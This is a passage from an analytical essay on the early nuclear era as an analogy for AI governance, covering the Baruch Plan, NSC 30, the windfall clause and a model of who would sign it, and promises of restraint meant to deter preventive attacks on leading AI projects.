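Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American government had lost hope in international control and kept negotiating for the propaganda value. The Soviet government also negotiated for propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Historians doubt that Stalin would have accepted any form of control. In December, ten members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

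Publicity had meanwhile made compromise harder. Baruch had repeatedly told Americans that the veto must go, which left him little room to back down. His critics thought the veto hardly mattered, because if one great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided.

### The break with Britain

Britain had joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner and expected the partnership to outlast the war. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat, until both decided to end it. They kept both agreements secret, and neither was a treaty.

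Shortly before Attlee's visit in November 1945, a reporter asked Truman about a claim in the House of Commons that Roosevelt and Churchill had made a secret atomic agreement at Quebec. Truman replied, "I don't think that is true," according to a transcript published by The American Presidency Project. He added that, as nearly as he could find out, the United States, Britain and Canada were equal partners in developing atomic energy. He may not have known the terms, as Zaidi and Dafoe write that most policymakers, including Truman, were unaware of an important wartime agreement with Churchill. They write that Truman ignored it once he found out.

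When Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in the summer of 1946, almost none of its members had heard of the Quebec or Hyde Park agreements with Britain. The Act prohibited any exchange of information on industrial uses of atomic energy, even with Britain, until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Leading members of Congress learnt of the agreements in 1947, and some were appalled that a foreign government had a say over American weapons. Britain gave up that say in January 1948. By then it was building its own bomb, which it tested in October 1952.

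The condition in the Act closely resembled the one in the joint declaration of November 1945, so Congress followed Truman's public statement while breaking Roosevelt's private agreements. Publishing those wartime agreements might not have saved them, since the reaction in 1947 suggests that some members of Congress would have rejected them anyway. But Britain would have found this out before relying on them. An AI company's private assurance to a government has the same weakness if the company's board or next chief executive doesn't know about it.

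### The decision to stay silent

The 1946 Act also made the president responsible for releasing atomic weapons to the armed forces. It allowed him to release them "for such use as he deems necessary in the interest of national defense", according to a staff study reproduced in The President and the Bomb (1952). The law did not specify those uses. In May 1948, according to an official history hosted by ICAAD, the secretary of the army asked the National Security Council for a position on starting atomic warfare if war came.

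The Council's staff replied in September, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, with a secret paper numbered NSC 30. In the National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare*, its formal title, the staff recommended taking no decision at all, either to use atomic weapons or not to use them, and none about when. They gave these reasons:

- Nobody could foresee the next war, so it would be imprudent to order or forbid any weapon in advance. If governments could not prevent the war itself, limits on particular weapons were unlikely to hold during it.
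- A decision in favour of using the bomb would achieve little, because military planners would prepare to use everything they had anyway.
- Any official discussion would reach the Soviets, who should never have "the slightest reason" to think the United States would even consider holding back. A mere suggestion of doubt might provoke the aggression that American policy was meant to prevent.
- Western Europe felt secure largely because of the bomb. A public debate on moral grounds would please the Soviet bloc and frighten America's friends.
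- The United States should restrict itself only as far as other countries agreed to international control, which the Soviet Union was blocking.

The staff also warned that the process of deciding, even if the government clearly chose in favour of the bomb, might confront the American people with "a moral question of vital security significance" before its full importance for security had become apparent. The staff argued that if the people were to make this decision, they should do so in an actual emergency, when the main factors would be at the front of their minds.

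An emergency is a poor time to weigh the moral question of whether to use the atomic bomb. Allen (1948), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs*, agreed with the paper but predicted that the public might force the use of the bomb even if the president opposed it, because he thought Americans would refuse to accept casualties that a shorter war could avoid. If Allen was right, postponing the question made a decision to use the bomb much more likely. The paper also made that decision more likely by concluding that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly.

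Officials had little time to raise such doubts. Butterworth, in *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Far Eastern Affairs*, complained that his office had received the paper only a few hours before comments were due. Zaidi and Dafoe cite NSC 30 as a policy kept vague so as not to upset the public, and describe it as released in 1948, though the public could not read it at the time. The paper protected the government's freedom to say nothing, which later governments also wanted when they refused to pledge no first use.

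### Who believed the declarations

People whom the bomb protected generally believed the American declarations. Time found that almost all moderate American newspapers welcomed Baruch's speech, although delegates at the United Nations privately called the veto clause "unrealistic". NSC 30 describes the bomb as under "American trusteeship" and credits it with making Western Europeans feel safer. The idea of a trust had changed since 1945, when Truman told the world that the bomb threatened no nation, and three years later officials valued the trusteeship because it threatened the Soviet Union. NSC 30 is evidence of that change, though its account of European opinion is an American judgement.

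Stalin had little reason to be convinced by American promises. He saw the bombing of Japan as an act against the Soviet Union, and after August 1945 he was fully committed to building a bomb. He also thought he could catch up, or compensate with larger conventional forces. By Patell and Guest's reasoning, he therefore needed to trust the Americans for only a few years. A clearer American promise would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme.

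Stalin was right about the Baruch Plan, in that the American government was not prepared to take serious risks to give up its bombs. But the United States did not attack the Soviet Union, though several American generals favoured striking before it had the bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. Truman's promise that the trust would not be violated may have made such a strike slightly harder to justify. Zaidi and Dafoe point more to circumstances to explain why it never happened: the public was tired of war, the army had shrunk, planners did not know where Soviet atomic plants were, and many officials thought they had plenty of time.

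### What secrecy bought and cost

Official silence about when the United States would use the bomb left the president free to decide and avoided an argument at home. It is harder to judge whether the silence helped deter the Soviet Union. The United States had destroyed two cities with atomic bombs in 1945, so Soviet leaders had good reason to believe it might do so again, whether or not it stayed silent. The staff's fear that a public debate would invite an attack therefore seems exaggerated, though nobody tested it.

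Secrecy about the weapons themselves also helped the United States by hiding how few it had. Zaidi and Dafoe put the stockpile at around 7 bombs at the end of 1946, 13 a year later and 50 in 1948. Publishing these numbers would have made Truman's claim to threaten nobody more convincing, but the bomb would have done less to protect Western Europe. A project that wants to reassure one audience and deter another may face the same conflict over what to reveal.

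Secrecy about the bomb hurt mainly the American government. A war plan of January 1946 called for 196 bombs because its planners did not know how many existed. Truman was shocked in 1947 to learn how small the stockpile was. The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, a much more accurate estimate than Groves's twenty. But secrecy rules kept them from challenging Groves, and his estimate helped persuade Truman that the monopoly would last.

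Declaring also had disadvantages. Zaidi and Dafoe report the historian John Lewis Gaddis's view that Truman lost bargaining power in late 1945 by committing the United States to international control before the Soviets had offered anything in return.

### A monopoly without a decisive advantage

The atomic monopoly would not meet either definition of a decisive strategic advantage that requires lasting control. It lasted only four years, during which the Soviet Union could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe. After demobilisation the Soviet army still had 175 divisions. The Western powers had about 775,000 soldiers on the continent, roughly half of them occupying Germany and Austria.

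By 1949 the United States had more than 100 atomic bombs, but its government still doubted that they would win a war. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper from 1950, expressed doubt that even an atomic attack that destroyed every planned target would make the Soviet Union ask for terms or would keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe.

American restraint in these years is weak evidence about what a dominant project would do, because the United States had practical reasons not to attack, and a project with a decisive advantage would have far fewer. The period offers better evidence about how rivals receive a declaration. Stalin distrusted the American offers even though the bomb could not have given the United States control of his country. A government that expected to become helpless would have more reason to want a promise, but believing a false one would also do it more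 harm.

### Zaidi and Dafoe's lessons for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe find it remarkable how far international control got. They argue that proposals that normally seem extreme can become official policy when a technology is frightening enough and a crisis has made people lose faith in ordinary politics. But some supporters will be cautious or cynical. Several American officials backed international control to please the public, to keep atomic policy within their own department, or to make sure the Soviets took the blame when talks failed. A project's declaration could attract the same kind of support inside the project, and lose it just as quickly.

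Zaidi and Dafoe do not think better policymaking alone would have produced an agreement in 1946. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would probably have looked to the Soviets like a threat to their survival. Equal military power, both nuclear and conventional, is one of the few changes they think might have helped, because the two sides could then have made matching concessions. This supports the case for AI companies to agree on terms while they are still closely matched.

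Zaidi and Dafoe warn against reading too much into the outcome of a single case, and they list many differences between nuclear technology and AI. Governments controlled early nuclear technology, while private companies do most of the work on AI. Nuclear tests and missile deployments are easier to detect from outside than progress in AI. Additional nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a country has a secure second strike, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further improvement stops being useful. An AI project that copied Baruch's offer would promise to give up something that might still be growing in value, and its rivals would find it harder to check whether it had done so.

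## Promises to share the benefits

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada offered other countries basic atomic science but held back the details of industrial production. A promise to share the benefits of AI can be just as selective, because a country that receives one benefit may still go without the others.

### What a project could share

Money is the easiest benefit to divide. A project could send cash to individuals, pay for vaccines or give the money to governments.

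The project could also give people access to its AI systems while continuing to run them on its own computers. Either the project or its government could then raise the price, restrict certain uses or cut people off. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign users' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A foreign hospital that relied on either model would have lost access without having any say in the decision.

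Computing power gives recipients more independence, because they can train or run systems of their own choosing. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes a divide between a "Compute North", whose governments have authority over advanced AI chips and can tax them, and a "Compute South", which has to rent them. To narrow this gap, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centres with an explicit duty to serve developing countries.

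Sharing the technology means handing over a trained model or the knowledge needed to build one. Recipients can keep using it if relations with the project worsen, but the project can't take it back from someone who misuses it. A project could also share decision-making, for example by giving outsiders a vote on what its systems may do.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines international AI benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* sorts the approaches into sharing development resources, sharing access to advanced AI, and sharing money. A project could share all three generously without letting anyone else decide how it uses its most powerful systems.

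A company can easily keep a promise to use AI "for the benefit of all" in one sense while breaking it in another. For example, a company whose AI invents a malaria vaccine might give the vaccine to every country but keep all its other profits, sell its best models only to its government's allies and let no outsider overrule it. Its managers could fairly say that everyone had benefited, but someone who had expected a share of the money or the power could just as fairly say that the company had broken its word.

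The phrase also leaves open whether people should become better off than they are now or catch up with the rich. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts average income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. He describes a "dream scenario" in which developing economies grow by 20% a year. At that rate, an income of $2,000 would rise to about $12,400 in ten years. But if American incomes grew by 10% a year, they would reach about $195,000, and the gap would more than double.

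Some benefits would also spread without any promise. Amodei points out that mobile phones reached most of sub-Saharan Africa through ordinary sales. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) distinguish this passive spread through markets from deliberate sharing. A company that counted its foreign sales as sharing could keep its promise without giving anything up.

### The windfall clause

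*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail how an AI company could promise to donate money. Long before it became extremely profitable, the company would sign a contract to donate part of its profits if they ever reached a level no company has reached before.

The amount depends on the company's yearly profits before income tax, compared with gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. O'Keefe and colleagues treat profits of at least 1% of world product as a windfall. They use a percentage because a sum that looks enormous today might be ordinary in a much larger economy. Their illustrative brackets work like those of an income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its bracket:

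| Profits as a share of world product | Share owed on profits in this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world product is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion, or 2% of it. The company owes:

- nothing on the first $100 billion;
- 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion;
- 20% of the remaining $1 trillion, which is $200 billion.

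The total is $209 billion, which is 0.209% of world product and slightly more than 10% of the company's profits. Shared equally among eight billion people, it would come to about $26 each.

Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06% of world product, so it would have owed nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues placed only one existing firm, the state oil company Saudi Aramco, in the second bracket or above, and they found no company in history that had reached the third. They included the 1% rate so that a company would start with small payments, which would test the system and make it harder for the company to argue later that it had never meant to be bound.

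The brackets would still leave a dominant company extremely rich. A company with profits equal to 20% of world product would owe about a third of them and keep about 13% of world product, before tax. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that their proposal shares the profits from advanced AI but leaves control of it in private hands.

### Who would receive the money

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible recipients for the donations but do not settle on one. A Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund would employ experts to find the projects that do the most good per dollar. A Windfall Trust would make every living person, or perhaps every adult, an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to agreed goals such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

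These designs would help different people. The charity evaluator GiveWell has found that preventing malaria does more good per dollar than handing out cash, so the expert fund might spend most of its money in the poorest countries. A trust would give everyone something, which might win it wider support. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the trust could also offer to buy the company or its assets, which might return some of the money to the company's owners.

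A company that promises to share its profits should choose the recipient beforehand. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from uranium while the atomic bomb was under development. It worried about criticism and nationalisation, so in 1946 it offered the colonial government money for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor refused because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits, and nobody else had a right to the money.

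A government could tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxes are often more legitimate than the clause and may be easier to enforce, and they don't want the clause to replace taxes. But governments spend taxes mainly on their own citizens. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) argues that countries other than the host can also have a legitimate claim on a leading AI company's profits, since the company may depend on their workers, data, energy and natural resources. Royalties or an internationally governed fund could reflect those contributions.

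### Whether a court would enforce it

Directors must act in their company's interests, so shareholders might sue them for promising to give away billions. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on the law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Its courts usually defer to directors about donations but expect a gift to be reasonable. Their guide to what is reasonable is the tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts worth up to 10% of its taxable income.

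A large windfall payment could exceed that limit. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should instead consider what the promise was expected to cost when the company signed it. They imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, which would owe about $488 billion a year. After they allow for the low probability and discount future payments by 10% a year, the promise costs about $650 million today. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave about $414 million in comparable dollars.

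This defence depends on signing early. If the same company had a 50% chance of earning those profits within five years, the calculated cost would be about $1.4 trillion, which directors would struggle to defend as a reasonable gift. A company that wants to make a large, legally safe promise therefore has a reason to make it while its success still looks unlikely.

The recipients would also need a way to enforce the company's promise. If they promise something in return, such as setting up programmes and publicising the company's role, the clause is an ordinary contract. If they promise nothing, American courts can still enforce some promises that other people have relied on, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. An influential summary of American contract law treats charitable pledges as binding even without proof that anyone relied on them, but courts in California and New York still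 require that proof.

O'Keefe and colleagues think shareholders would have about three years after the signing to challenge the clause. Even a successful challenge might not stop the payments, because courts are reluctant to cancel an innocent third party's contractual rights. But this applies only to a contract with definite terms. If a company had merely promised on its website to benefit humanity, a judge would not know how much to order it to pay.

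### How a company could avoid paying

O'Keefe and colleagues consider several ways to evade the clause:

- **Moving profits to a related company that has not signed.** The clause can bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group.
- **Paying shareholders first.** Companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their debts, and a binding windfall payment would be a debt.
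- **Selling the AI to a company that has not signed.** The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth.
- **Keeping profits low through unnecessary spending.** The brackets reduce this temptation, since a company always keeps at least half of each extra dollar it earns.

If an AI company promises to share a portion of its profits, the hardest problem is probably that those profits may be low. AI companies have good reasons to spend heavily, and one could become dominant while putting nearly all its income into chips and data centres and reporting little profit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest basing payments instead on the company's stock market value, which is harder to push down without angering shareholders. The company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. Another variant limits how much each investor can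 earn, as OpenAI once did.

A company rich enough to trigger the clause might also be able to bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. O'Keefe and colleagues propose giving the recipients shares in the company, making the company pay their legal costs, and letting them use any AI that would help the company in court. O'Keefe and colleagues admit that these measures cannot guarantee the survival of the rule of law.

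### A model of who would sign

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' race model. They kept its measure of enmity between rivals and its payoffs of 1 for winning safely and 0 for a disaster.

Bova and colleagues define the pledge as the share of the prize that the winner gives to good causes, and donation enmity as how much less the companies value the prize when it goes to those causes. If donation enmity is 0.4, every company values a fully donated prize at 0.6 of its full value, whoever wins it. A full pledge therefore removes any reason to cut precautions in order to win.

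The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company risks giving money away while its rivals keep theirs. Each company compares a race in which everyone has signed with one in which nobody has.

In the model's main example, two companies have an enmity of 0.5, and their capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Without a clause, the model's formulas give an average chance of disaster of about 23% and an expected payoff of 0.58 for each company. With a full pledge there is no disaster, and each company's payoff is 1 minus its donation enmity, so both gain by signing if donation enmity is below about 0.42.

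Companies have more reason to sign a pledge when the race is more dangerous. With five companies instead of two, the average chance of disaster rises to about 45% and the expected payoff falls to 0.33. The companies would then accept a full pledge with a donation enmity as high as 0.67, which means they would sign even if they liked the chosen causes less than a rival's victory.

### Whether the leader would stay

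Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that sign a clause while evenly matched would rarely want to withdraw once one of them is ahead. On average, companies that know each other's capabilities will often accept a clause at higher levels of donation enmity than companies that do not.

That average has an important exception. The next table shows each company's payoff once both know how far ahead the leader is, using the example with two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and a donation enmity of 0.4.

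| Lead | Leader, no clause | Leader, full pledge | Follower, no clause | Follower, full pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The follower always prefers the clause. The leader prefers it only when the race is close, because without it the leader would have to take serious risks to stay ahead. A leader that is 0.5 ahead can take full precautions and still win the whole prize, so the clause only reduces its winnings. In this example, the lead is greater than 0.3 about 72% of the time, and in those cases the leader would be better off without the full pledge it had signed.

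Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a leader who would be safe anyway does not gain from the clause, and that leaders would often want to renegotiate. With a lead of 0.2, for instance, a pledge of about 71% would be enough to make the race safe, and the leader would get 0.71 instead of 0.6. Their finding that few companies would leave is therefore least reliable for a dominant project, which is so far ahead that it no longer fears its rivals.

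The result also depends on large pledges. Under O'Keefe and colleagues' brackets, a company earning 2% of world product would give up about 10% of its profits. In the model, a 10% pledge would lead a leader with a lead of 0.2 to raise its safety only from 0.40 to about 0.43. A clause of that size could fund a great deal of charity but would hardly slow the race.

The model's results also depend on the assumptions that the winner can divide the prize like money, that nobody can win a windfall without risking disaster, that a disaster hurts every company equally, and that the winner pays what it promised. Real companies might doubt the last assumption most.

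### Offers from a coalition of democracies

Governments can offer more than a company can, including chips, trade and military protection, and they often want something in return. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, develop the technology quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI (the "carrot") to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy.

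Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. In his account, the coalition's adversaries would become increasingly isolated until they were better off giving up the competition, accepting the benefits and not fighting "a superior foe".

Amodei gave more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Coalition members would share chips and chip-making equipment with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would also cooperate on defence and help developing countries benefit from AI, for example by coordinating drug approvals. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that were not natural allies could join if they met the coalition's standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join.

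The physicist Max Tegmark attacked the 2024 version in *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that if the West adopts this strategy, China almost certainly will too, and both will neglect safety to win. He calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose if either one finishes, because he expects people to build AGI before they know how to control it. On that view, nobody would live to receive the benefits the coalition promises.

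He would rather have countries develop "tool AI", meaning systems that people can control and use for specific goals, and hold back AGI until its developers can show that it is safe. Each country would adopt safety standards in its own interest. The United States and China could then coordinate their rules and jointly pressure other countries to follow them. Smaller countries would still face pressure, but from two great powers instead of one coalition.

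One reader of Tegmark's post thought the dispute depended on whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Amodei fears such rule enough to want democracies to lead. If AGI could be controlled, Tegmark's main objection would fail, but a rival would still have to decide whether to trust the coalition's offer.

An authoritarian government would have particular reason to hesitate before accepting such a promise. Amodei also hoped that democracies could use better AI to provide information that autocracies could not block, and that this would gradually favour democracy everywhere. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the benefits as a "sweetener" to stop autocracies from competing, after which the same technology would help to defeat their censorship. Citizens might welcome that, but their rulers would see that they could lose power by accepting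 the offer, and might keep racing to avoid having to accept it.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026) objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of whatever the coalition chooses to distribute. Many of them have weak cyber defences and overstretched health systems, so AI-enabled attacks could hurt them badly. The institute doubts they will cooperate with a system that rich countries designed without them.

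### Sharing or leverage

States that share benefits often have strategic motives as well as a wish to help the recipients. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the research organisation that published Dennis and colleagues' report, lists several in its summary. By sharing benefits, the United States could win markets from China and build support for its own approach to AI. It could persuade countries to adopt common safety rules by making access depend on them. It could also make losing the race seem less bad, or share defensive tools that protect everyone, such as systems for detecting new pandemics.

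Sharing with conditions is not necessarily coercive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that countries be allowed to import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their regulation of AI. This condition concerns the danger of the chips themselves, so a country could meet it while disagreeing with the United States about trade, human rights or a border dispute.

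The coalition asks for more in return. In the 2024 version, countries receive benefits for supporting a political strategy, and rivals receive them for giving up a competition that they may think protects them. The coalition would presumably judge for itself whether a country had done enough. This is a bargain over power, though it might still be a good one and might even prevent a war.

What the leader shares also affects how much leverage it gains. Money that people have spent and models they have copied are hard to take back, but the leader can stop selling chips or switch off access to a system at any time. A country whose hospitals and tax offices depend on that system would find it very hard to refuse the leader's requests. Other governments may become careful about offending the leader even if it never makes a threat.

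A promise is closer to sharing if recipients keep getting the benefits even when they disagree with the leader about other matters. The project could set only the conditions needed to prevent misuse, let an independent body decide whether a country has met them, and give long notice before withdrawing access. Even then, Barnett and Scher ask what recourse anyone would have if a party with sole control of AI development broke the agreement.

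### What a checkable promise must specify

Outsiders can check a promise to share benefits only if it specifies what to measure and when. The windfall clause does this much better than the coalition's offer, though neither does it completely.

| What the promise must specify | Windfall clause | Amodei's coalition |
|---|---|---|
| What is shared | Part of a company's profits | Chips, drug approvals, defence and other benefits |
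| How much | A formula, with illustrative rates | Not specified |
| When sharing begins | When profits pass 0.1% of world product | When a country joins |
| Who receives it | Three possible funds | Members, with some help for developing countries |
| What recipients must do | Depends on the fund | Meet the coalition's standards |
| Who measures it | Company accounts, and world product estimates from a body such as the World Bank | Not specified |
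| Who can demand it | The fund, in court | Not specified |

A promise should also explain how its terms can change, since a project could otherwise rewrite the payment formula when the first large payment came due. A promise of access to AI should specify which models people will get and how soon. If it is loosely worded, the project could satisfy it with a system two years behind the best one, leaving the recipients far weaker than the project.

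A company could fit the essentials of a benefit-sharing promise into one paragraph. It might promise to pay 10% of its group's pre-tax profits each year to a named trust for everyone alive, starting when those profits first exceed $500 billion. An outside auditor would publish the figures by a fixed date. The trust could sue for any unpaid money, and the company would need the trust's consent to reduce the percentage.

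## Promises not to use the advantage against other states

A company could give a tenth of its profits to everyone alive while its government used the same AI to disarm another country. Rival governments therefore want a promise about how the leader will treat them. Without a promise they believe, they may try to stop the project before it succeeds.

### Why a rival might attack first

Political scientists call an attack preventive if it is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". They think a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence whether or not the rival can control it. An uncontrolled system might threaten everyone, and a controlled one might leave other countries as helpless as the Aztecs were against the conquistadors.

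Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, by methods ranging from covert interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff, in which no state would dare to seek such a monopoly, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why a rival might attack a nuclear power despite the extreme danger. The rival might hope that a limited attack with cyberweapons or conventional missiles would lead only to a limited war. If the alternative was permanent helplessness, the risk of escalation could seem worth taking. *The Manhattan Trap* describes three cases in which a state could race towards superintelligence without a serious risk of war. It could do so if its adversaries did not understand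 what was at stake, if it kept the project secret, or if its adversaries thought they could win the race. A promise not to use its advantage against them might create a fourth case, if they believed it.

Oscar Delaney of IAPS has estimated how likely such attacks are if the United States leads and China wants to stop it. Delaney gives a probability to each of three claims, assuming each time that the earlier ones are true:

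- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
- China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60%).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The product of the first two, 42%, is the implied chance that China seriously disrupts American AI, whatever the United States does next. Much of this disruption could fall short of war. Delaney thinks China would be most likely to use cyberattacks, followed by anonymous sabotage, such as hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, and then assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear attacks, in that order.

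Burdette and Demelash (2025), researchers at the American think tank RAND, examined three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. That is compatible with Delaney's estimate, since a country can suffer a cyberattack without going to war over it.

Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts that threats of sabotage would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to attack, because superintelligence will probably emerge in many small steps and intelligence about a rival's progress is unreliable. If both sides threatened to attack anyway, each would watch the other with "an intensity verging on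 paranoia", and a mistake could start a war.

These objections make a planned attack less likely, but they do not rule out a panicked one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may disagree about who is stronger. Even unjustified fears of a disarming attack could make states quick to use force in a crisis.

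### What a promise could change

*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND's full report on the subject, sets out the conditions that make preventive attacks more likely. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's founders, quotes its four main variables:

- how power is expected to shift
- how well an attack would work
- how much an attack would cost
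- how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems, including the prospect that the rival will make excessive demands once it is stronger

A leader's promise not to use its advantage against other states mainly affects how much its rivals fear it. The leader can make an attack on its data centres less likely to succeed by spreading them out and protecting them, but that does not make its rivals any less afraid.

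A simple calculation based on Patell and Guest's formal model shows how a promise that only partly convinces a rival could still prevent an attack. Suppose a rival would lose an amount c in a preventive war, and a larger amount V if the leader gained a decisive advantage and destroyed it. If the leader left it alone, it would lose nothing. A rival that wants to keep its expected losses low will attack only if:

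**chance that the leader destroys it > c ÷ V**

If destruction would be four times as bad as war, the rival attacks when it puts the chance of being destroyed above 25%. Suppose it sees a 70% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would get it, and a 70% chance that the leader would then use it to destroy the rival. Multiplied together, these give a 34% chance of destruction, so the rival attacks. If a promise lowers only the last figure to 50%, the chance of destruction falls to 24.5% and the rival holds back, even though it still thinks the leader is as likely as not to break its word.

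The example assumes that a preventive war would certainly stop the project and that governments calculate this way. Under these assumptions, a weak promise matters most to a rival close to its threshold. It would make no difference to a rival that was sure it would be destroyed, or to one that did not expect the project to gain a decisive advantage. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts do not currently see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching, so China may be far from the threshold.

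RAND's researchers also found that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The leader might therefore strike first to keep others from catching up. A leader that promises only not to conquer anyone would still be free to launch such an attack.

### Whose survival restraint protects

Patell and Guest say restraint rules out "trampling", which means using a decisive advantage to undermine another country's survival. They do not say exactly what has to survive. A country can keep its name, borders and population while losing its government, or keep its government while losing most of its influence.

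Delaney counts China as disempowered if the Communist Party loses power or the country is no longer a great power. The United States could cause either without conquering China. Its influence campaigns might bring down the party, or its industry might grow so fast that China no longer mattered much. Even if the United States showed restraint, it could still outgrow its rivals, so a Chinese government that cares about its rank would have something to fear.

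China's leaders will decide whether to attack, and they fear for their own position, so a promise that protects China but not its government would do little to reassure them. But the United States should not promise to keep the Communist Party in power, because Chinese citizens may want to replace it. A reasonable compromise would be to promise not to use AI to overthrow the government or help others do so, while accepting any change Chinese citizens bring about themselves.

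As Patell and Guest argue, restraint serves American interests as long as the ability to overpower a rival is worth less than the reduction in the risk of war. Some Americans would still consider even this promise an undue concession. But a government with no wish to destroy China gives up little by promising not to, though it can no longer use the threat as leverage in negotiations. If war is as unlikely as RAND's researchers think, the promise achieves less, but it still requires little sacrifice from a government that means to keep it.

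### Alternatives to restraint

Even if states promise not to use a decisive advantage against each other, one of them may still gain it. Katzke and Futerman would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until countries can do so together. They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody raced and will race only if it expects others to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state would race whatever the others did. If Katzke and Futerman are right, states mainly need a way to check that nobody is cheating.

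They are optimistic about such checks because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. That is doubtful, since the companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public and use many of the same chips to develop new models and to serve customers. Shared dangers could still make an agreement attractive. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds misuse, loss of control and the spread of AI to a mathematical model of the race, and finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

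States could instead keep building AI while making sure nobody gets too far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat of sabotage to preserve this balance. Mazarr proposes that the United States invest enough to keep up, protect its own systems, and exchange formal commitments with China not to attack each other's AI progress. A balance gives each side some protection even if the other's promises turn out to be false. It does much less for countries outside it, because two equally strong powers can each dominate a weaker third country.

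*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, rather than try to win the AGI race or slow it down. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter its adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller model the strategy on measures that stabilised the Cold War.

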